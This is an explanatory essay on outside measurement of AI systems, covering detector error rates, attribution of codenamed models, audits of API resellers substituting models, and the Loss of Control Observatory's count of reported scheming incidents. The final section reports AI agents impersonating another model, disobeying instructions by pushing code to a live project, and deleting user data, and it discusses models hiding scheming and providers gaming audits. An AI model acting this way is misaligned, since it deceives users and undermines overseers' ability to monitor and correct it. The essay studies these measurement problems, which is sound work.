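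A detector's measured error rate also depends on which of its labels count as AI use. Pangram and GPTZero can label a text "mixed" as well as "AI" or "human". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT came out, so almost any flag was a mistake. Both rarely labelled these essays "AI". When the researchers also counted "mixed" as AI use, Pangram made far more mistakes and GPTZero only slightly more. Accepting GPTZero's less confident labels as well raised its error rate about tenfold. The researchers couldn't use these old essays to measure how much AI writing the detectors miss, so they relied on earlier studies for that.

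False positives can also fall mainly on particular groups. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a 2023 study of seven detectors, one of which flagged nearly 98% of English-test essays by Chinese students. The detectors rarely flagged writing by native speakers. Turnitin, which sells a detector, later reported a significant gap only in texts shorter than 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026).

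In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts from an editing service, all by non-native English speakers. For manuscripts written before ChatGPT, the false-positive rate ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for Log-rank. The four detectors that relied on simple measures of word predictability all flagged almost everything.

The service's human editors had also corrected each manuscript, so Park and colleagues could test whether better English reduced false positives. Editing cut the false-positive rate of one detector, MAGE, from 17% to 8%, but raised that of another, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25% to 32%. A writer who pays for editing to avoid suspicion could therefore attract more of it. The study included no AI-written texts, so Binoculars' lack of false positives could mean that it is accurate or that it rarely flags anything.

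A detector's overall error rate can hide differences between kinds of writing. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) found that on short texts, a single cut-off produced false-positive rates that varied widely from one kind to another. It recommends testing each group of writers separately and never judging an individual on a short-text detector alone.

Comparing two detectors doesn't show which one is right. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labeled AI-written and 500 that it had labeled human-written. GPTZero gave a different label to 108 of the first group and 10 of the second. The 108 disagreements, about a fifth of the first group, could be Pangram's false positives, GPTZero's misses, or a mix of the two. The labels alone can't show which, though the reporters would know how their articles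 were written.

### Who noticed in practice

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* counts 1,783 comments. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* says the researchers read the comments before posting them from dozens of accounts. Some accounts had invented identities. One claimed to be a domestic violence counsellor, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*.

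The Decoder reports that users didn't notice the AI-generated posts. According to Ho (2025), the forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers wrote to them as part of the study's disclosure plan. The moderators then told the forum's 3.8 million members. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) says the principal investigator received a warning.

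Some readers may still have suspected individual comments and said nothing. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask readers about both AI and human comments, since a reader who suspects everyone would also have suspected the AI. The case does show that a busy, well-moderated forum could go four months without exposing a fairly large operation. We know about this one because its operators confessed, and the people running other operations have less reason to confess.

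On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became famous in early 2026, observers instead had to tell whether people were behind the agents' posts. Some posts seemed to show agents claiming to be conscious, founding religions and writing manifestos against humanity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) argues that most of these came from accounts that people were directly prompting. It sorted accounts by the timing of their posts, on the theory that agents post at regular intervals unless a person is involved.

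A security breach took Moltbook offline on January 31, and operators had to log their agents back in. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the site returned, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This fits the theory that irregular timing indicates a person steering the account, because people actively using their accounts would notice the outage sooner. But the evidence is indirect, since the researchers had no list of which accounts people were steering. A person who scheduled posts with a simple script would also look like an independent agent.

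Moltbook tried to keep humans out, but *When Agents Talk* (2026) found that people got past its checks to post large amounts of spam. It also notes that even genuine agents follow files in which their owners describe their beliefs and personality, so the distinction between an agent's post and a person's is unclear.

*Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) acknowledges that it didn't verify that the accounts it studied were non-human. The busiest account made 6,384 posts in 15 days, or one every three and a half minutes around the clock. No person types at that rate for two weeks, but a spam script could, whether or not it used a language model.

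### When the AI signs its work

On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, observers can often identify an AI agent's work without a detector. Many of the pull requests (proposed changes) that AI coding agents submit come from the agent's own account or carry its signature. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) describes AIDev, a dataset of these pull requests, as containing nearly a million.

Labels on this scale let researchers study what happens to agents' work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects. About 13,000 had a recorded review, and for 59% of those, all the reviewers were also agents. According to the study, a person may have looked at the code without leaving a comment, so the record can understate human involvement.

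The labels are good evidence that an agent took part, but a missing label is much weaker evidence that none did. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) notes that developers also have agents write code and submit it under their own names. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) treats every pull request without an agent's signature or a bot label as human, and warns that this undercounts agents.

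Undisclosed agent work also affects comparisons between agents and people. Suppose that projects accept 80% of the changes people write and 60% of the changes agents write, but agents wrote a quarter of the changes credited to people. The acceptance rate for the "human" group would be 75%, and the measured gap would be 15 points instead of 20. If developers submit only the agent's best work under their own names, the error would be harder to predict.

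Researchers can find some of the hidden work by searching beyond the pull request. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) cites work by Khosravani and Mockus, who found agents' names in the notes attached to individual code changes even when the pull request didn't mention them. This method still requires the agent to be named somewhere. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* tries to avoid that requirement by training software to recognise five agents from the style of their pull requests. But the software learned from 33,580 labelled examples, and developers who hide an agent's involvement may also edit its work, which could change that style.

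### Estimating a share without judging each case

An observer who can't tell which posts are AI-written may still be able to estimate how many are, with the formula that recovered the true share of AI-written essays in Schnell's example. With $q$ for the flagged share, $\text{se}$ for sensitivity and $\text{sp}$ for specificity, the true share is

$$p = \frac{q + \text{sp} - 1}{\text{se} + \text{sp} - 1}$$

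Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 120 of 1,000 posts, or 12%. Correcting for the detector's error rates gives an estimated share of AI-written posts of $0.07/0.85$, or 8.2%. About 74 of the flagged posts are then AI-written and 46 are human-written, but the calculation doesn't show which ones are which.

If the specificity is really 0.90, the estimate drops to $0.02/0.80$, or 2.5%. A similar error in the sensitivity changes the estimate much less. If the sensitivity were 0.80 instead of 0.90, the estimate would rise only to 9.3%. When nearly all posts are written by humans, a small change in how often the detector flags human posts makes a big difference to the total number flagged.

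The 8.2% is also subject to chance, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points for 1,000 posts. If the observer measured the detector's specificity on only 200 posts known to be written by humans, the margin grows to about 4 points. Collecting more unlabelled posts would then barely narrow the margin, so the observer should test the detector on more human posts instead.

The formula works badly when a judge can hardly tell AI from human, because the denominator is then close to zero and magnifies every error. The table gives the denominator for several of the judges above, calculated from the published results.

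| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sum minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People talking to GPT-4 or a human (Jones and Bergen's earlier test) | 46% | 67% | 0.13 |
| Botometer at 0.76, all accounts (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser) | 20% | 97.5% | 0.18 |
| Botometer at 0.76, German politicians and bots (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser) | 10% | 94% | 0.04 |
| Participants reporting adaptive bots (La Gatta and colleagues) | 53% | 84% | 0.37 |
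| Pangram on rewritten abstracts, by field | 55–74% | 99.98% | 0.55–0.73 |

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser mention a study by Keller and Klinger, who used Botometer with the 0.76 cut-off and classified 9.9% of German political parties' Twitter followers as bots. Applying the formula to that figure gives about 42% with Botometer's error rates for all accounts and about 98% with its error rates for German politicians. I would not believe either number, and the 9.9% is no better supported.

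Pangram, by contrast, flags human abstracts so rarely that the formula roughly amounts to dividing the flagged share by the sensitivity, which is lower in the health sciences than in the social sciences. If Pangram flagged 5% of abstracts in both fields, the true share would be about 6.8% in the social sciences and 9.1% in the health sciences. Comparing the flagged shares would hide this difference. Similarly, if scientists switch to a model that Pangram catches less often, the flagged share will fall even if they use AI as much as before.

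An observer therefore needs the detector's error rates on the kind of text being checked. Posts from the same forum before late 2022 are a reasonable source of human writing for measuring specificity, if people still write in much the same way. To measure sensitivity, the observer can have current models write replies to the same threads and see how many the detector catches. Choosing the instructions for those models is the hard part. The Zurich researchers gave their accounts invented life stories, and an observer who tested a detector only on a model's default style could badly overestimate how many such accounts the detector would find.

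## Telling which model is behind a name

On 11 March 2026 a free language model called Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. OpenRouter described it as a "stealth model" and did not name its maker. Many developers soon decided that it was DeepSeek V4, the next major model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but a week later a different company said the model was its own.

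### The case for DeepSeek

Baptista (2026), in *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing*, described the clues to who built Hunter Alpha shortly before its developer was identified. The model's profile page listed a trillion parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and a context window of a million tokens. A token is a short piece of text, and the context window is how much text the model can handle at once. Chinese outlets had reported similar figures for DeepSeek V4 and expected its release as early as April. When asked, Hunter Alpha answered that it was Chinese and had learned mainly from Chinese text. It gave May 2025 as the end of its training data, as DeepSeek's chatbot also did. It would not name its developer. Daniel Dewhurst, an AI engineer, gave the most weight to how the model reasoned, because "reasoning style is hard to disguise".

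Umur Ozkul, who runs independent AI benchmarks, disagreed. Ozkul compared Hunter Alpha with DeepSeek's existing models and concluded that it was probably not V4, because it handled tokens differently and appeared to have a different architecture.

Ozkul was right. The Standard reports that Xiaomi, the phone and car maker, identified Hunter Alpha as an early test build of its MiMo-V2-Pro. OpenRouter's *Hunter Alpha* (2026) now gives the same identity. Luo Fuli, who runs Xiaomi's AI team, used to work at DeepSeek.

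The clues pointing to DeepSeek were weaker than they looked. Nobody outside DeepSeek could query V4, so people were comparing the size and context length on a profile page with rumoured figures. The rumoured size may also have been wrong, since Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, reports that the August version of V4 Pro has 1.7 trillion parameters.

As with the clues to AlphaStar's accounts, the value of a clue depends largely on how many other candidates it would fit. Suppose an observer starts by giving DeepSeek a one in four chance, then finds a clue that would certainly fit DeepSeek's model but would also fit half of its rivals. The odds double from 1:3 to 2:3, which is a 40% chance. A second clue of the same strength raises the chance to 57%, but only if the two clues are unrelated. Size and context length are probably related, since a company building a flagship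 model is likely to want both to be large.

One chance in four was arguably too high to begin with. OpenRouter's page shows that earlier codenamed models came from Mistral, xAI, OpenAI and Nvidia. In February another one, Pony Alpha, had turned out to be part of GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, which confirmed this after five days. So developers already had a recent example of a Chinese company other than DeepSeek testing a major model under a codename.

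In August, after the mistaken attribution had been corrected, the newsletter *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* still described Hunter Alpha as V4's debut.

### When a close relative is available

That newsletter was about another codenamed model, Ox Alpha, which appeared on OpenRouter on 20 August. This time observers could compare it with GLM-5.3, which Zhipu (now usually called Z.ai) already offered to the public.

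TinyFish's *221000 developers sent their code to a model* lists three pieces of evidence linking Ox Alpha to Z.ai. An error message exposed internal software names that pointed to Z.ai's systems, and error code 1214 matched one that Z.ai's own service uses. Ox Alpha's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, also matched GLM-5.3's in all 30 tests. Tokenizers are useful evidence because services usually report how many tokens a prompt used, and two different tokenizers will rarely give the same counts on 30 unusual strings.

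The newsletter reports that, despite this evidence, suspicion moved from Zhipu to Microsoft after a later claim that Ox Alpha used one of OpenAI's tokenizers. OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* now identifies the model as Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, so the first guess was correct. A tokenizer match would be weak evidence on its own, since one company can adopt another's tokenizer. The error messages were better evidence of who was running the service.

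### Recognising a model by its writing

Dewhurst's belief that a model can be identified by its style has some support. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek and collected 11,000 answers from each. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers per model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

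Much of the signal is in word choice. When the researchers removed punctuation and shuffled the words, a classifier trained on the result still identified the model with 88.9% accuracy. ChatGPT tended to use "certainly" and "such as", while Claude tended to use "according to" and "based on". When every word was replaced by a placeholder, headings, lists and bold type were enough for 73.1% accuracy. Accuracy was still 91.4% after another model had paraphrased the answers, but summarising them cut it to 58.1%.

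Versions of one model are harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of the model Qwen2.5, accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. So an observer with a set of anonymous answers may be able to tell that they came from Qwen rather than Claude, but not which version of Qwen wrote them.

An observer who can choose the questions can use simpler tools. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Anyone who could recognise a model could vote for it every time. For every model they report, more than 90% of replies to "Who are you?" revealed the model's family, but the Arena discards votes from conversations that mention a model's name. So the researchers collected 50 answers per prompt from each of 22 models and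 trained a simple classifier on word counts. With well-chosen prompts, it identified a given target model with over 95% accuracy. Maths questions and prompts in languages other than English worked especially well.

That 95% comes from test sets in which the target wrote half the answers. If all 22 models appeared equally often, the target would write one answer in 22. With 5% errors in each direction, only about 48% of the flagged answers would be the target's. A second prompt would raise this to about 95% if the classifier's errors on the two prompts were unrelated. Observers of a codenamed model can send as many prompts as they like, so such random errors are not their main problem.

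### When the true maker is not on the list

Huang and colleagues assumed that the attacker had a full list of the models in the Arena and could query each one. Developers looking at Hunter Alpha had no full list of candidate models and could not query them all, because MiMo-V2-Pro was not yet public.

A classifier of this kind divides 100% of its confidence among the models it was trained on, so if the real author is missing, all of that confidence goes to the wrong models. Sun and colleagues tested this with six models, the original five plus Microsoft's Phi-4, by leaving one out of training and then running the classifier on that model's answers. The classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT when Grok was left out, and 76.0% of DeepSeek's to Phi-4 when DeepSeek was left out. Collecting more answers would make the wrong attribution look more certain.

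Such resemblances can arise because developers train models on other models' output. Sun and colleagues took two base models from different companies and trained both on the same ChatGPT-written conversations. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would score 50%. Two models can therefore write alike because they learned from the same text. That may be why Hunter Alpha reasoned like a DeepSeek model. Luo's background could also explain it, or Dewhurst may have overrated the likeness.

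Text from new versions of known models is also hard to attribute. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested attribution on newer model versions and different kinds of text from those used in training. Their method, which estimates how probable the text would be from each model family, was right 74.27% of the time, and the next best method about 65%, even though the correct family was among the choices.

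A classifier can answer "unknown" when its confidence is low. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) trained a classifier on 17 image generators and tested it on pictures from ten others, repeating this with five different splits. The confidence cut-off accepted 95% of pictures from known generators. Confidence fell below the cut-off for many unfamiliar generators, but the classifier confidently attributed most pictures from Midjourney 6, DALL·E 3 and Grok-2 to generators it knew. Low confidence is therefore a useful warning that a picture may come from a generator missing from the classifier's list, but a confident answer doesn't rule that out.

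### Comparing a service with the genuine model

Checking whether a model is the one named is easier than identifying an unknown model. A customer who pays a reseller for GPT-5 doesn't have to search all possible makers. If the customer also has reference access, meaning they can query a copy known to be genuine, they can compare the two directly.

One answer from each won't do, because a model can give a different answer each time. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore treated the problem as a comparison of two distributions. Their test works roughly like this:

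1. Send the same prompts, several times each, to the genuine model and the suspect service.
2. Measure how alike the answers are within each source and between the two.
3. Shuffle the labels showing which source each answer came from and measure again, hundreds of times. This shows how large a difference chance produces.
4. Flag the service if the real difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

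In the version that Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe, two answers are more alike the more positions they have with the same character or token. If $\bar k$ is average similarity, $G$ the genuine answers and $S$ the suspect ones, the difference is

$$\text{MMD}^2=\bar k(G,G)+\bar k(S,S)-2\,\bar k(G,S)$$

When both sets of answers come from the same distribution, answers from different sources are as similar as answers from the same source, and the result is close to zero. The 95% cut-off sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, at least when an honest service runs the model exactly as the tester does.

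The rank-based uniformity test needs only one answer per prompt from the suspect service. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, generate 100 answers to each prompt with the genuine model, running it on their own hardware. They score every answer by how far down the genuine model's list of likely next tokens its actual tokens fell. Then they find where the suspect's score $s_i$ ranks among the $m=100$ genuine scores $s_{ij}$:

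$$r_i=\frac{1}{m}\Big(\#\{j:s_{ij}<s_i\}+U_i\cdot\#\{j:s_{ij}=s_i\}\Big)$$

$U_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the suspect is genuine, $r_i$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If another model is answering, the ranks tend to cluster, perhaps near 1 because it chooses words the genuine model is unlikely to use. A standard test measures how far the ranks from 100 prompts depart from an even spread.

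The test readily detected a hidden prompt that encouraged the model to ignore its safety rules. It did much worse at detecting compressed copies, which store the model's numbers less precisely to save money. It often detected 4-bit copies but hardly ever detected 8-bit copies of two of the three models tested. Missing those copies may not matter much to a customer, since a copy that is so hard to tell from the original probably gives much the same answers.

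Observers can run the genuine model themselves only if its maker has released the weights. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the maker's official service as the reference, so its test also works for closed models such as Claude and GPT. The test asks for obscure numerical facts at the edge of what the model knows. Common facts and very obscure ones are useless, because every good model gets the common ones right and the model's answers to the very obscure ones keep changing. The genuine model answers the questions in between the same way each time, sometimes wrongly, and other models often answer them differently.

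The test first measures how often the genuine model gives a different answer when asked the same question again. For Claude Opus 4.6, this happened on 4.3% of 681 questions. To be cautious, Fang and colleagues use the upper 99% confidence bound on that rate, roughly 6.4%, and flag a service only if it disagrees with the genuine model significantly more often than that. A service that answered all 681 questions would need to disagree on a little over 8% of them to be flagged.

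In trials on 16 services, the test caught all 155 substitutions that might save a reseller money or trouble, and it raised no false alarms on the 16 genuine pairings. With so few genuine pairings, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%. Another 28 genuine pairings tested in September also raised no false alarms, which lowers that limit to about 7%.

### Why honest services set off alarms

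Companies that host a model decide how much randomness to allow, whether to penalise repeated words, and what system prompt to use, often without publishing these settings. Each choice changes the distribution of answers, so a test for any difference will correctly detect one, but an observer may mistake it for evidence that the model was swapped. Larger samples make this mistake more likely because they let the test detect smaller differences.

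Sometimes a test flags a model for a trivial reason. Zhu and colleagues found that Gao, Liang and Guestrin's test flagged one company's copy of the Mistral model every time. The service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. Once they restored the space, the test flagged the copy in only 21% of trials.

Fang and colleagues measured the problem by giving genuine models different roles, levels of randomness and background documents. Under these conditions, Gao, Liang and Guestrin's test wrongly flagged 29 of 30 genuine services, and LLMmap, a popular fingerprinting tool, wrongly flagged 19. Fang and colleagues' own test flagged none and still caught all 60 substitutions. The comparison may favour their test because they adapted the rival methods themselves. But a plausible reason for the gap is that a change of role alters how a model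 phrases an answer more than which year it gives for an obscure event.

A cheating host can also swap only some of the answers. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for this that allows for honest differences in settings. It starts by measuring how surprising each answer is to the claimed model. For an answer of $L$ tokens,

$$z=\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{L}(s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sigma_t^2}}$$

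where $s_t$ is how improbable the model finds token $t$, on a logarithmic scale, and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the average and variance it would expect at that point. An honest change in settings tends to shift all the scores together. So the test picks the level of randomness that brings the whole batch as close as possible to an average of zero, and then counts the answers that still score above 3. To decide how many are too many, Mei and colleagues ran the genuine model under 16 to 19 plausible configurations. They set the limit high enough that none of these would trigger it more than 5% of the time.

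They then tried the test on 26 honest services, using 200 requests per audit, and on mixtures in which a substitute model wrote 10% of the answers.

| Claimed model | Longest answer | Substitute | Highest false-alarm rate at any honest service | Chance of catching 10% substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 30 tokens | Qwen3.6-27B | 3.5% | 33% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 400 tokens | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.2% | 69% |
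| Gemma-4-31B | 30 tokens | Gemma-4-26B | 0.3% | 89% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 400 tokens | Gemma-4-26B | 6.9% | 100% |

The first row shows that a closely related substitute is hard to catch. About 20 of the 200 answers come from Qwen3.6, and the test raises an alarm only if at least eight answers are very surprising. Qwen3.6 is the previous release of the same model, so most of its answers would be normal for Qwen3.8. Doubling the number of requests raises the chance of catching the substitute from 33% to 62%.

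Across all 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions, the median chance of detection was 99%. But in one combination, where Qwen3.6 came from its developer's own platform and gave long answers, the test never detected 10% substitution in audits of 200 requests, and doubling the requests didn't help. It detected 25% substitution only 7% of the time.

The allowance for honest settings was necessary. When Mei and colleagues left word-repetition penalties out of their list of configurations, the test falsely flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 27% of short-answer audits. In 79% of short-answer audits and 99% of long-answer ones, it also flagged a service that openly adds its own instructions. But the allowance can also hide real substitution. When the researchers gave two older tests the same tolerance, neither could detect 10% substitution by Qwen3.6 or Gemma-4-26B at all in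 short answers.

### Resellers that may not sell what they advertise

Resellers offer access to well-known models to people who are barred from the official services or can't afford them. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found that 187 research papers had used 17 such resellers. They tested eight models from each of three popular resellers with LLMmap, which sends a model a fixed set of questions and finds the closest match in a library of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases (46%), the closest match was not the advertised model.

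That figure is uncertain because it depends on LLMmap's error rates. Zhang and colleagues tested LLMmap on six services they ran themselves, using known models, and found a false-alarm rate of 3% and a miss rate of 5%. With those rates, the formula used earlier for the share of AI-written posts gives a true share of about 47%. But Fang and colleagues found that LLMmap wrongly flagged 5 of 16 genuine services even with their settings unchanged. Using that false-alarm rate instead lowers the estimate to about 23%. This lower estimate may be too low, because the two groups set the tool up differently and it correctly identified all eight official services in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

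Some matches are also more suspicious than others. In four of the 11 cases, LLMmap matched the advertised model to a larger or newer one from the same family, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini. A reseller would be unlikely to save money that way, and the tool may have confused related models. Six other cases look more suspicious, including one reseller's GPT-4o-mini, which most resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small free model, and two resellers' GPT-5, which most resembled GLM-4-9B. Even these matches were poor, which could mean that the model actually answering was missing from LLMmap's library.

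Resellers' models could pass the fingerprint test and still perform much worse than the official version. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed, yet they scored about 37% on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 84% for the official service. Zhang and colleagues could not tell why. They also stress that a mismatch doesn't show that a reseller meant to deceive anyone, since the reseller may have bought access from somebody else. Whatever the cause, the uncertainty damages the 187 papers, because readers can't be sure that the results came from the model named.

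Fang and colleagues' own survey flagged fewer services, 7 of 28 across six platforms. Six of the seven claimed to be Claude models. Some of the mismatches were far too large to be chance. One platform's Claude Sonnet 4.6 disagreed with the official answers 43.8% of the time, while the genuine model disagreed with itself 1.3% of the time. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price, and the test flagged five of the cheaper versions but only one of the more expensive ones. A fault in the test would be a poor explanation for this difference, since the test was the same for both, though the cheaper versions might also have run with different settings.

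### Tests that the provider can recognise

All these methods assume that the provider treats a test query like any other. A provider that recognises a test query may handle it differently, for instance by sending it to the genuine model. Providers are most likely to recognise unusual or fixed questions, so Zhu and colleagues use prompts from ordinary conversations, and Fang and colleagues generate new questions for each reference model. Neither group claims that its test would work against a provider that could recognise every query. A provider can also change models soon after passing a test.

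An auditor can rely less on style if the provider cooperates. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose that an auditor prepare a secret pattern of word choices for each model before the model is deployed. The provider's system then adds the pattern to the short summary of the model's reasoning that users see alongside the answer, and the auditor can check for it later. This check covers only the summary, so a provider could still have another model write the answer.

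Comparison with an official service also treats that service as the standard. It can show that a reseller's Claude differs from Anthropic's, but if Anthropic changed its own model, an honest reseller's would change too, and a new comparison would still find that the two match.

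## Which events users notice and report

Even when outside observers know which model is behind a name, they learn how it behaves for other people mostly from what users choose to post. The Loss of Control Observatory collects such posts from X (formerly Twitter) and counts the cases in which an AI system seems to have acted against its user's wishes. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs it with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

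### What the Observatory counts

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the method and the first five months of data. It defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that the system's user or developer doesn't want. One collected post describes an agent that failed to start Claude Opus as its user had asked, then pretended to be Opus for seven hours.

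The counts also include "scheming-related" behaviour, which may involve only disobedience or only concealment. For example, Gemini pushed code to a live project although its instructions forbade this. Many unwanted file deletions are also counted. The hundreds of "loss of control" incidents in a headline therefore include many that nobody would call scheming.

Users can only report the scheming they notice, so the Observatory's count of incidents posted on X leaves out any that stay hidden. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no clear cases of models misreporting their own reasoning, and they suggest that such cases may be too subtle for users to spot. If models became better at hiding their scheming, the count could fall even as scheming increased.

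The people who post are also an unusual group. According to the British newspaper Eastern Eye, software developers using AI at work posted most of the cases recorded in 2026. Developers know that their peers want to hear about a deleted database, but many can't share screenshots because their employers' code is confidential.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The Observatory's search covers more than 1,000 keywords. A post must mention AI and include an image or a link to a shared chat. It must also contain either a word associated with scheming, such as "disobey" or "delete", or a sign of alarm, such as "yikes". About 3.4 million posts met these conditions between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026.

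A cheap language model, instructed to keep borderline posts, then removed those that were clearly irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.6 read the rest, including the text in screenshots, and scored each from 0 to 9 for how strong and credible the evidence was. A score of 5 means that the post shows a transcript or screenshot and that scheming-related behaviour is a more plausible explanation than an ordinary mistake, though the evidence may be partial, the behaviour minor or the source doubtful.

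| Stage | Number left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 | – |
| Posts that passed screening | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts that scored 5 or more | 895 | 0.5% |
| Incidents after removal of duplicates | 698 | 78% |

Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5. A cut-off of 6 would have left only 182, so the total depends heavily on how Claude treats borderline posts.

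To remove duplicates, software grouped posts with similar wording. It then merged groups whose posts named the same product and kind of action within 60 days, if their wording overlapped a little. This step mattered because one agent's deletion of a user's emails drew 112 of the 895 posts.

The software also wrongly merged six posts about Claude deleting data that described six different losses. The researchers split that group, and they also split five posts about the coding service Replit into five incidents. The Replit split looks wrong. By their own descriptions, one of the five was a later report of a database deletion already in the group, another was a follow-up about a wiped codebase also in the group, and a third was a round-up of several companies' mishaps. The database deletion also appears to be the well-known one from July 2025, three months before the study began.

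The researchers reviewed only groups of three or more posts, so a single post retelling an old story in new words could easily count as a new incident. A few such duplicates would hardly change the total of 698, but duplicates would inflate the counts for later months most, because by then there were more old stories to retell.

### A check on 52 posts

To test how well language models could do the scoring, Shaffer Shane and colleagues picked 52 posts, some with examples of each behaviour and some with none. Two experts scored every post. Nine language models then each scored every post three times.

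The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

$$\kappa = 1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the number of posts that one rater scored $i$ and the other scored $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if the two sets of scores were unrelated. The formula gives 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Because it squares the differences, a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point one.

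The two experts agreed with each other at 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with their consensus at 0.77, the best result of the nine models, and was very consistent across runs. This doesn't show that Claude judges better than a person, because the consensus was usually the average of two people's scores, which is less noisy than one person's and so easier to agree with. The researchers also chose Claude because it did best on these 52 posts, and a model chosen this way usually does a little worse on new material.

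The check doesn't give Claude's sensitivity or specificity at the cut-off of 5, and the count depends on both. If Claude wrongly gave a 5 to one in 2,000 of the screened posts that contain no real case, about 90 of the 895 reports would be false, or a tenth. An error rate of one in 250 would raise that to about 730, or four fifths. The 52 posts in the check are too few to distinguish these two rates. Even if all 52 had been non-cases and Claude had made no mistakes, the true error rate could still have been as high as one in 18.

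A better check would take fairly little work. Two people could read a random 200 of the 895 posts and estimate the share of convincing cases to within about seven percentage points. They would also need to sample the rejected posts to see what the pipeline misses. The first screen discarded 3.2 million posts, so if just one in 10,000 described a real incident, it wrongly discarded about 320.

All this would still measure only agreement about posts, because an expert looking at a screenshot doesn't know for certain what happened on the user's computer.

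### The 4.9-fold rise

The Observatory found 65 incidents in the first 32 days of the study and 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold rise. Chance is unlikely to explain the increase, since a rough calculation that allows for incidents clustering on certain days puts the underlying rise between 3.4-fold and 7-fold. But these are reported incidents, so we can't tell from the counts whether AI behaviour changed.

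Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the growth in incidents with the growth in two kinds of post. Posts that passed the first screen rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and posts that mentioned AI along with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. Incidents grew much faster than both, so it is unlikely that the whole rise came from X users complaining more about AI. When the researchers allowed for both kinds of post in a statistical model, growth in incidents fell from about 47% a month to about 27%, which is roughly a 2.6-fold rise over four months. Growth in these posts therefore explains a good part of the increase in incidents, but much of it remains unexplained.

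The comparisons don't account for a change in what people use AI for. Most complaints about AI don't require an agent that can delete files or change its own permissions. If people moved from chatbots to agents, reports of agents misbehaving would grow faster than complaints in general, even if each agent was as well behaved as before. This move may well have happened, because several new coding agents and OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, came out during the study. Users may also have learned that a complaint gets more attention with a full screenshot of the agent's actions. If so, complaints that would earlier have scored 3 or 4 would score 5.

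A hypothetical example gives exactly the observed rise with no change in behaviour. Suppose that people ran 1 million agent sessions in the first month and 1 in 1,000 went wrong in a way the Observatory would count. If 6.5% of those 1,000 events ended up in the count, the total would be 65. Now double the sessions to 2 million and keep the failure rate at 1 in 1,000. If users become 2.45 times as willing to post, about 16% of the 2,000 events reach the count, and the total is 319:

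$$2 \times 2.45 = 4.9$$

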